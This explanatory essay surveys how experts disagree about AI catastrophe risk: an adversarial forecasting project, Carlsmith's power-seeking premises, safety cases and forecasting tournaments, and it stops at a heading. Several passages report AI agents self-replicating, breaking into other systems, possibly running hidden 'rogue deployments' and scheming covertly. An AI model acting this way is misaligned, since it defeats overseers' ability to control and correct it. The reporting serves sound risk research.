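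Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and tried to find cruxes. A moderator attended most of the calls, about 35 in all. Between calls, the participants argued on a private forum. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk chosen by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with outside experts.

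| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median estimate at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Raised their estimate | 0 | 5, plus one who corrected a typing error |
| Lowered their estimate | 6 | 4 |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Another had come to think it more likely that AI would take over without killing everyone. One sceptic doubled an estimate at one point because most of the others' estimates were higher, which is the kind of conformity that critics of Delphi worry about.

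### Four explanations for the gap

One of the four explanations Rosenberg and colleagues tested was that the groups had not engaged enough or didn't understand each other. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about itself. The worried group knew, for example, that sceptics consider it very hard to kill literally everyone. The report calls this moderate evidence against the explanation in its body but strong evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the organisers themselves compared the lists and nobody ran anything like Caplan's ideological Turing test. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

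Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. No single question that would resolve by 2030 accounted for more than a small part of the typical gap.

Expectations about the longer term explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the worried group put the probability at 88%, the sceptics at 90%). But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and powerful systems that nobody deploys widely.

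The groups came closest to agreeing when the question covered a thousand years and a wider set of disasters: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these disasters happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

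(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up.) The groups disagree about the kind of disaster to expect as well as its timing. The sceptics' median estimates for the three kinds of extinction before 2100 add up to about 0.06%, and nearly all of their 7.6% is for disasters that humanity survives. The worried group's estimates for the same three kinds of extinction add up to 15.5%.

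The last explanation was a difference in worldview. As one worried participant put it, sceptics multiply the chances of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group multiplies the chances of everything that must go right for it to survive. If five things must go wrong, each with a 25% chance, the risk is 0.1%. If five things must go right, each with a 95% chance, humanity has a 77% chance of surviving, so the risk is 23%. Neither set of numbers looks extreme, but the results are close to the two groups' starting estimates. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

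### How much is a question worth?

Rosenberg and colleagues needed a way to compare cruxes. Their "value of information" measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer to a question. Let u be someone's current probability of catastrophe, c their probability that the crux comes true, u₁ their estimate if it does and u₀ their estimate if it doesn't. A consistent person's current estimate is the weighted average of the two later ones:

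u = c × u₁ + (1 − c) × u₀

In the published example, a worried participant who puts the risk at 25% gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7).

The size of a move from p to q is

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

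and the value of information is the average size of the move:

VOI = c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u)

The logarithms make a change from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would in percentage points. With base-10 logarithms, which reproduce the study's figures, the fall to 6.2% scores 0.0536 and the rise to 29.7% scores 0.0025. Weighted by their probabilities of 20% and 80%, the two scores average 0.0127. The best possible question, whether AI will in fact cause the catastrophe, would score 0.244. A crux that has one chance in five of cutting someone's estimate by three quarters therefore scores only about 5% as much as the best possible question.

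The organisers identified each participant's most valuable question. Its median value was 5.3% of the maximum in the worried group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already contributes 0.1%. One sceptic, who started at one in a hundred million, saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the estimate, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic concluded that the estimate must already be too low and raised it tenfold.

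Some popular questions had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group, including whether economic growth in the United States would average 4% or more until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. Another question was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the worried group 10%, but the median member of each group expected it to change their view only slightly. If AI solved such a problem, the median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12%, compared with 0.10% if it didn't, and the median worried participant expected to become slightly less worried.

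Each group's most valuable question due to be settled by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the worried group's was about five named alignment researchers, whose change of mind would not change the median sceptic's view. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated their peers' opinions as a sign that persuasive new evidence had appeared, but the result also shows how little each group trusted the other's judgement.

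### Why opponents can't simply expect to converge

"Value of discrimination" measures how much the answer to a question is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. A question can be valuable to both of them without bringing them closer together. If their forecasts are a and b, their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a), and the value of discrimination is today's disagreement minus the disagreement expected after the answer arrives. A negative value means that the answer is expected to move them further apart.

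To calculate the expected disagreement once the crux is resolved, the study combines the two people's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds. In its example, Alice gives human-level AI a 99% chance and catastrophe 60%, while Bob gives each 1%. If such AI arrived, both would put catastrophe at 60%. If it didn't, Alice would stay at 60% and Bob would fall to 0.4%. Their disagreement is now 1.28. It would fall to zero if the AI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't. Their combined probability that it arrives is 50%, so the expected disagreement is 0.77. The value of discrimination is about 0.52, which makes this an excellent crux.

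It works because Alice and Bob disagree so strongly about whether the AI will arrive. If they gave it the same probability, they could not expect their gap to shrink at all. The study's examples happen to illustrate this. Besides the worried participant at 25%, it describes a sceptic at 1% who also gives a crux a 20% chance, and who would move to 3.37% if it came true and 0.41% if it didn't. Suppose it were the same crux for both:

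| | Worried participant | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Crux comes true (20%) | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.8 points |
| Crux doesn't come true (80%) | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.3 points |

The dispute would nearly vanish if the crux came true, but the expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24, the same as the gap now. This holds for any crux to which two people give the same probability, because each person's current estimate is the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by that probability. The exception is when one of the answers would reverse which person has the higher estimate, which makes the expected gap larger than the current one. On the study's logarithmic measure, this pair's expected disagreement grows by about 30%.

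People who want a productive crux should therefore look for an event that one side expects and the other doesn't, so that each side can expect the other to change its mind.

### The best shared crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for longer ones. The strongest convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents.

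To show its effect, the study uses a pair from the middle of the ranking, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, was at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. If the evaluator found the abilities, they would move to 0.22% and 30.5%, widening the gap. If it didn't, they would move to 0.196% and 19.4%. Their combined probability of a positive finding was about 22%, so their expected disagreement is 5.35% smaller than their current one.

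Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into a fall in the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. They seem to have applied the 5.35%, which comes from the logarithmic measure, directly to the gap in points. Weighting the two later gaps by their probabilities instead gives about 21.7 points, a fall of 4.6%, so about 95% of the gap remains under either calculation.

The crux would also narrow the disagreement mainly by moving one side. Evaluators will probably find nothing, which would make the worried group slightly less worried. Members of that group disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught it in time.

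A 5% reduction is disappointing, but a single question could hardly have reduced the disagreement much further. If two people knew of one answer that would settle their dispute, they would probably disagree less already. Several answers together might reduce it more, but the organisers didn't ask for forecasts based on combinations of answers.

### Where that crux stands in late 2026

The question's criteria require the evaluator to conclude that state-of-the-art models can make detailed, executable plans to duplicate themselves without direct human help, gather the resources they need on their own, and, outside a controlled environment, resist attempts to shut them down. The evaluator must have seen these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it.

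The replication criterion looks closest to being met. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that openly available models can already break into simple targets and copy themselves there. Real conditions are harder, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that agents could not yet replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques. As for resources, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that AI can get into other organisations' systems, but keeping enough computing power to run a frontier model is much harder.

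The evidence on avoiding shutdown is weakest. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. But Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes METR's view that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) still attributed the full set of abilities to future systems. In October, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because of their limited capabilities.

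On this evidence, the question is still open. It could resolve "yes" at any time before the end of 2030, when it will otherwise resolve "no". With four years left and the replication criterion perhaps already met, the median sceptic's 1% forecast of a "yes" looks too low. Even so, a "yes" would have raised that sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe only to 1%, far below the worried group's 20%.

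### How far to trust the study

The organisers deliberately recruited people with strongly opposed views. This makes sense for studying a dispute, but people who can argue a firm position well may be unusually unlikely to abandon it. The study provides less evidence about the many researchers in between, such as those near the 5% median in the 2023 survey. Open Philanthropy's staff also helped choose the worried participants, which could matter if the foundation favoured a particular version of the case for concern. The sceptics did most of the work, so the worried group had less exposure to the other side than "eight weeks" suggests.

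The definitions drew criticism too. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that he shared most of the worried group's estimates but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. He found the emphasis on extinction potentially misleading. He also asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that served them well. The objection is strong, especially for the dates 2045 and 2450. But the definition of catastrophe can't explain most of the gap between the two groups. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the worried group said 32% and the sceptics said 1%.

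The ranking of cruxes is fragile because each group had only 11 people. When the organisers resampled the participants, they found that the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise.

They drew new groups of 11 at random from the same people, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ranking each time. Among the sceptics' questions, only the top one stood out, beating each of the others in about three quarters of the draws. The worried group's top questions, including the one about METR, kept their ranks more consistently.

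A more basic problem is that people may not know what would change their minds. The organisers asked the worried group twice about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. After ten minutes' thought, the median participant expected such disasters to raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour, the median participant expected the disasters to lower it to 17%. Worried participants also tended to say that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had started to pay attention.

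These 22 people spent weeks on each other's arguments and hardly changed their views. This is the main finding, and it doesn't depend on those forecasts. The list of cruxes is more provisional, but the organisers published the questions, the individual estimates and the data, so others can check the rankings or propose better questions. The participants remain anonymous and, unlike Kahneman and Hertwig, didn't write their own concluding statements.

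### Letting AI help design the test

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter in the Linda dispute, has since tried giving part of the work to AI. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) brought together two camps who disagreed about how people judge crowds. Viewers tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the camps disagreed about whether viewers do so even more when that group is also a minority where they live.

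Language models extracted each camp's claims, organised them to show where they conflicted, and suggested experiments. The researchers refined the suggestions into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. They varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. The overestimation was indeed greater when the two matched. After seeing the results, the camps moved closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

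Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their AI-assisted collaboration with one without AI, so the convergence may be due more to a clear experiment than to the software. They also suggest that an AI can serve as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That would be harder in a dispute about AI risk, where one side may distrust the model or the company that built it. Drafting candidate cruxes requires less trust, because both sides can reject the bad ones. A model could produce hundreds in an afternoon, and the opponents could then quickly estimate a probability for each and keep those on which they differ most.

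## Does splitting an argument into premises show where experts part?

Participants in the 2023 project looked for future events that would change their estimates of the risk. Another way to locate a disagreement is to split the case for catastrophe into premises and ask each person how probable each one is. People whose overall estimates are far apart may then find that they agree on most of the premises.

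The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy. It splits the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070, and the probability of each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true. The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are advanced (they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion), planning (they make and carry out plans) and strategically aware (they understand what they could gain from power over people).

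| Premise | What it claims | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
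| Disempowerment | This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Here an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach, which includes more than extinction. Multiplying the six numbers gives 5.1%.

Carlsmith wrote a reason for each number, so readers can dispute both. For example, he gave a 35% chance that high-impact failures would not happen, partly because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings first. He also acknowledged that the numbers were very uncertain. Low and high guesses for the premises produced overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above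 10%. The note doesn't give new figures for the premises, so readers of the report can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

### Dividing a gap among the premises

Imagine a second reader who gives the six premises 90%, 90%, 80%, 80%, 70% and 95%. The product is about 34%, nearly seven times Carlsmith's. Logarithms show how much each premise contributes to that gap, because they turn a product of ratios into a sum:

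ln(34.5/5.14) = ln(90/65) + ln(90/80) + ln(80/40) + ln(80/65) + ln(70/40) + ln(95/95)

1.904 = 0.325 + 0.118 + 0.693 + 0.208 + 0.560 + 0

Alignment difficulty accounts for 0.693 of the 1.904, or 36% of the gap. Disempowerment accounts for 29%, timelines for 17%, high-impact failures for 11% and incentives for 6%. The two readers should therefore mostly discuss how hard alignment is and whether people could contain a system that had already done great damage. They can skip whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. If the second reader accepted 40% for alignment difficulty and changed nothing else, their total would fall from 34% to 17%.

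A premise with a large share of the disagreement isn't necessarily easy to settle. These two readers might argue about containment for years. Timelines matter less to their disagreement, but events will eventually show whether APS systems are possible. The measure also treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as slightly larger than the step from 10% to 90%, so it magnifies disagreements among sceptics and shrinks those among people who think catastrophe likely.

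### What divided the reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and published twelve of the reviews. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities rather than words like "plausible". The reviewers included AI safety researchers, philosophers, an anonymous software engineer from an AI research team and an anonymous computer scientist. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters nearly the same questions.

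| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
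| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

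Two reviewers are missing from the table because they didn't answer every question separately. One, the computer scientist, put the total below 0.001%, and the other, AI safety researcher Nate Soares, put it above 77%. Soares's figure is almost four million times Thorstad's.

The reviewers disagreed least about incentives, a premise that everyone in the table except Thorstad put between 50% and 90%. Answers ranged from 10% to 90% on timelines and from 10% to 95% on high-impact failures. Thorstad's extreme total comes mostly from his answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, which together account for 84% of the gap between him and Carlsmith.

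Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070 but thought the later failures were likely if someone did. The engineer expected the systems but thought warnings and feedback would prevent a trillion-dollar failure. A survey that collected only totals would record them as agreeing. If APS systems arrived tomorrow and neither changed any other number, Wallace's total would rise to 17%, while the engineer's would stay below 3%.

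Splitting the argument into premises separated a disagreement about values from several about facts. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the premises on timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty, so they were not sceptical about powerful AI or the difficulty of controlling its aims. But they gave 5% to disempowerment, against his 40%. They also gave only 40% to the premise that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a matter of ethics, and so thinks a forecasting record counts for less on it. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, partly because the values of AI systems that escaped correction might be only slightly wrong, or even better than human ones.

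A premise-by-premise record is also easy to update. In 2022, Lifland gave the timelines premise 65%. If later progress in AI led him to raise that to 95%, his overall estimate would go from 30% to 44% without any change in his views on alignment or containment.

### Do long chains push the answer down?

Soares thought Carlsmith's total was far too low and blamed the format for part of the error. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he points out that people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Whatever the subject, six such steps produce a total of 1.6% and three produce 12.5%, a range that includes Carlsmith's 5%.

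In the standard example of this error, known as the multiple-stage fallacy, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which implies less than a 2% chance of winning. After Trump had passed four stages, the same method still implied only 25%, while prediction markets were at 74%. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, who argues that Silver probably judged the later stages using his original beliefs about Trump, instead of imagining what he would believe once Trump had passed the earlier ones. Trump's win doesn't by itself prove the forecast wrong, since unlikely things happen, but the mistake is easy to make.

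A small calculation shows how much dependence between premises can matter. Suppose governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. A trillion-dollar failure and a failure to contain it each have a 10% chance if governments are competent and a 90% chance if they are incompetent. Overall, each event has a 50% chance, so a forecaster who treats them as independent multiplies 50% by 50% and gets 25%. The true figure is ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41%. The first failure is evidence that governments are incompetent, so it raises the chance of the second from 50% to 82%.

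Some of the reviews fit this pattern. Soares's own quick answers gave 77% with three premises and 69% with six, although he was trying to avoid the problem. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, well below his stated 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, against a stated 1%. (Multiplying medians need not give the median total, and some people's totals may include scenarios outside the premises, so not all of this difference is error.)

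Soares objects more deeply to which side has to prove every step, and the two groups in the 2023 project differed on the same point. One could argue instead that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. Someone who assigned these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% (not Soares's own numbers) would put survival at 22.5%.

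In replies published alongside the comments, Carlsmith agrees that the format can mislead, but thinks some claims do require several things to happen. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them deserves a very low probability, and merging its steps would only hide how many things have to happen. He also doubts that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, since an unprepared world might still get lucky. If one factor, such as government competence, affects several premises, he would make it a separate premise.

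Carlsmith had already tried a shorter version of the argument with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check because by then he was used to his six original numbers.

The bias distorts the total more than it distorts the picture of where two people disagree. If both readers give a premise half the probability they should, the ratio between their answers and each premise's share of the gap between their totals stay the same. The shares become misleading when one reader corrects for the bias and the other doesn't. Organisers can check for this by asking for a total before anyone sees the premises. In Kokotajlo's case, the difference between the product of his premise probabilities and his stated total makes up about 16% of his gap with Carlsmith, and none of the six premises accounts for it.

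### Experts who reject the split

Several reviewers objected to the premises themselves. Wallace suspected that nobody could work out how to build APS systems without also learning much about their goals, in which case alignment difficulty isn't a separate question from timelines. Garfinkel was wary of relying on the idea that AI systems have "objectives". The computer scientist gave no answer on alignment difficulty and thought the framing neglected links between misaligned AI and deliberate misuse. Lifland thought that asking about catastrophe made people underestimate how many actors would have to behave well, so he wanted to ask how humanity could reach a stable state in which no company or country releases a dangerous system. Carlsmith replied that this broader question would bring in too many other risks.

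There is no single correct way to split the argument into premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rearranges Carlsmith's premises into a different set of claims and adds preconditions, including that some systems will know they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. The choice of split also affects how much of the gap between two readers each premise accounts for. For the imagined second reader, alignment difficulty had the largest share, at 36%. If Carlsmith had merged high-impact failures and disempowerment into one premise, that premise would have had the largest share, at 40%, and the two readers would have started their conversation there although neither had changed an opinion.

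An expert who rejects the premises should therefore be able to write a different set instead of having to express the objection as six numbers. Otherwise, a sceptic who thinks "objectives" is the wrong concept might enter 15% for alignment difficulty, and a reader would wrongly assume that the sceptic accepts the concept and expects good engineering to solve the problem.

### Maps that show how premises depend on each other

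A map can show dependencies that a single chain of premises leaves out. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to chart the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Each box is a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity, and an arrow between two boxes means that information about the first should affect the estimate for the second. For instance, whether advanced AI will act as an agent affects whether it would try to redesign itself, which affects how suddenly its abilities could grow and so the chance of catastrophe.

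In such a map, government competence would have its own box, with arrows to both the trillion-dollar failure and the failure to contain it. The computer would run the model thousands of times, each time choosing a level of competence and using it for both events. The forecaster who wrongly got 25% would get 41%, without having to work out any conditional probabilities in their head. The map can also include rival theories, so an expert can dispute an arrow as well as a number.

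Getting experts to fill it in proved hard. The MTAIR team decided that asking for probabilities was premature until they knew whether experts meant the same things by the same words. They designed an exercise where experts sort cards bearing AI safety terms into piles and explain their choices. When they described this work, they had tried it only among themselves and had not worked out how to summarise the results. They also saw a risk of bias, because the numbers could come mainly from people who were already worried. For example, experts disagree about what a "mesa-optimiser" is (roughly, a trained system that has developed an optimisation process of its own), and those who aren't already worried about mesa-optimisers usually can't give a useful probability that they will appear. The team accepted that the map of concepts might be more valuable than any estimates.

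Carlsmith's format was cruder, but busy people completed it. Automation might reduce the work of building richer models. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) used language models to convert written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into networks of linked probabilities in minutes instead of weeks. Like the podcast study's extraction of premises from interviews, this method can organise only what people have already expressed or implied. Meyer also calls the validation preliminary.

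### Safety arguments with their objections attached

Engineers use a related practice called a safety case, or assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires people writing a safety case to look for "defeaters", which are doubts about or objections to a claim, its evidence or a step in the reasoning. They attach each defeater to the part of the argument it challenges, and must then refute it, change the system or the argument, or explain why they accept the remaining risk. This lets an outsider see which objections are still open.

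*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable cyber risk, examining a fragment with seven parts that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. At 90% each, confidence in the whole would be only 48%. The same arithmetic that kept Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe low makes safety hard to establish here, because the developer has to prove every step. Independent arguments for the same claim could lower the confidence needed in each part.

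Barrett and colleagues also suggest prioritizing defeaters by how much each one could reduce confidence, whether it breaks the logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. Using logarithms to divide up a gap doesn't account for that work, which would help readers choose between a large disagreement they can't settle and a smaller one they can.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a real developer's argument. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that such harm would require both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and that the model lacked at least one. DeepMind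 had also listed some defeaters, and six outside reviewers spent about four person-months looking for more.

The reviewers challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth by pointing to two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks missed a single bad change, so nobody had to hide anything. The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

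The reviewers also found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. A supporter of the safety case could answer that specific point with more realistic tests. But contact with DeepMind was limited to a clarification before the project and a chance to comment on a draft, so the exercise was a single round of criticism and doesn't show which defeaters DeepMind could have refuted.

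### Has anyone tested whether this changes minds?

The closest thing to a test comes from the same circle of researchers. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working beside people. They wrote a safety case that lists defeaters and the status of each. They also designed tests of whether the manager who approves the system can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They tried their approach on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as well.

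Barrett and colleagues report that they changed the safety case as they wrote it because of this work, and they withdrew an inherited justification about oversight. But they haven't yet given the tests to anyone. Bloomfield also helped invent Assurance 2.0, so trials by people with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

None of these projects measured whether opponents moved closer together after seeing their disagreement laid out. Carlsmith's experience gives little reason to expect a large effect. After reading the superforecasters' reviews, he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but didn't move far towards theirs. He suspected that much of the dispute was about how to weigh considerations both sides already knew, and a list of premises doesn't explain why people weigh them differently.

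A trial would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask pairs of experts who disagree for their probabilities, show half the pairs which premises account for the gap between their estimates, and have every pair talk for an hour. They could then compare the two halves on how far the estimates moved and how many people could name something that would change their minds.

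## Can forecasts that come due settle longer-range disputes?

Most of Carlsmith's premises are about what will happen by 2070, so nobody can check them for decades. Meanwhile, experts who disagree about them can forecast nearer events, such as next year's AI benchmark scores, and see whose forecasts are more accurate. This helps with the longer-range dispute only if people who forecast near events more accurately also tend to forecast distant ones more accurately.

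### Forecasts that can fail

Nobody can refute a prediction that AI will "soon" become dangerous. A checkable forecast needs exact wording, a deadline, a probability and a resolution source, which is the dataset, publication or person consulted to determine whether the event happened.

Small differences in a question's wording can decide how it resolves. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released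 both models. If the question had been only about "restricting AI", forecasters could have argued over whether the suspension counted.

A scoring rule then turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The most common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

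A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 30% and says so can expect 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Saying 50% would raise the expected score to 0.25, and saying 0% would raise it to 0.30.

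The Brier score barely distinguishes one small probability from another. If the century ends without a catastrophe, a forecast of 0.12% will score 0.0000014, and a forecast of one in a million will score almost the same. The score works much better for events that might well happen.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and asked the same 169 participants about both near-term and long-range events. About half were superforecasters, and the other half were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats.

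Participants first forecast alone, then superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the mixed teams debated and forecast again. Finally, each team read another team's written reasoning and could revise its answers once more. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they also designed the incentives to reward persuasive arguments only when those arguments made other people's forecasts more accurate.

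The median AI expert ended up giving a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. Four months of debate had changed few minds, so the institute held a follow-up in 2023 between worried experts and sceptics.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four were about AI test results, and both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated all four. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The last column is the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

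| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

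### How much the olympiad result counts

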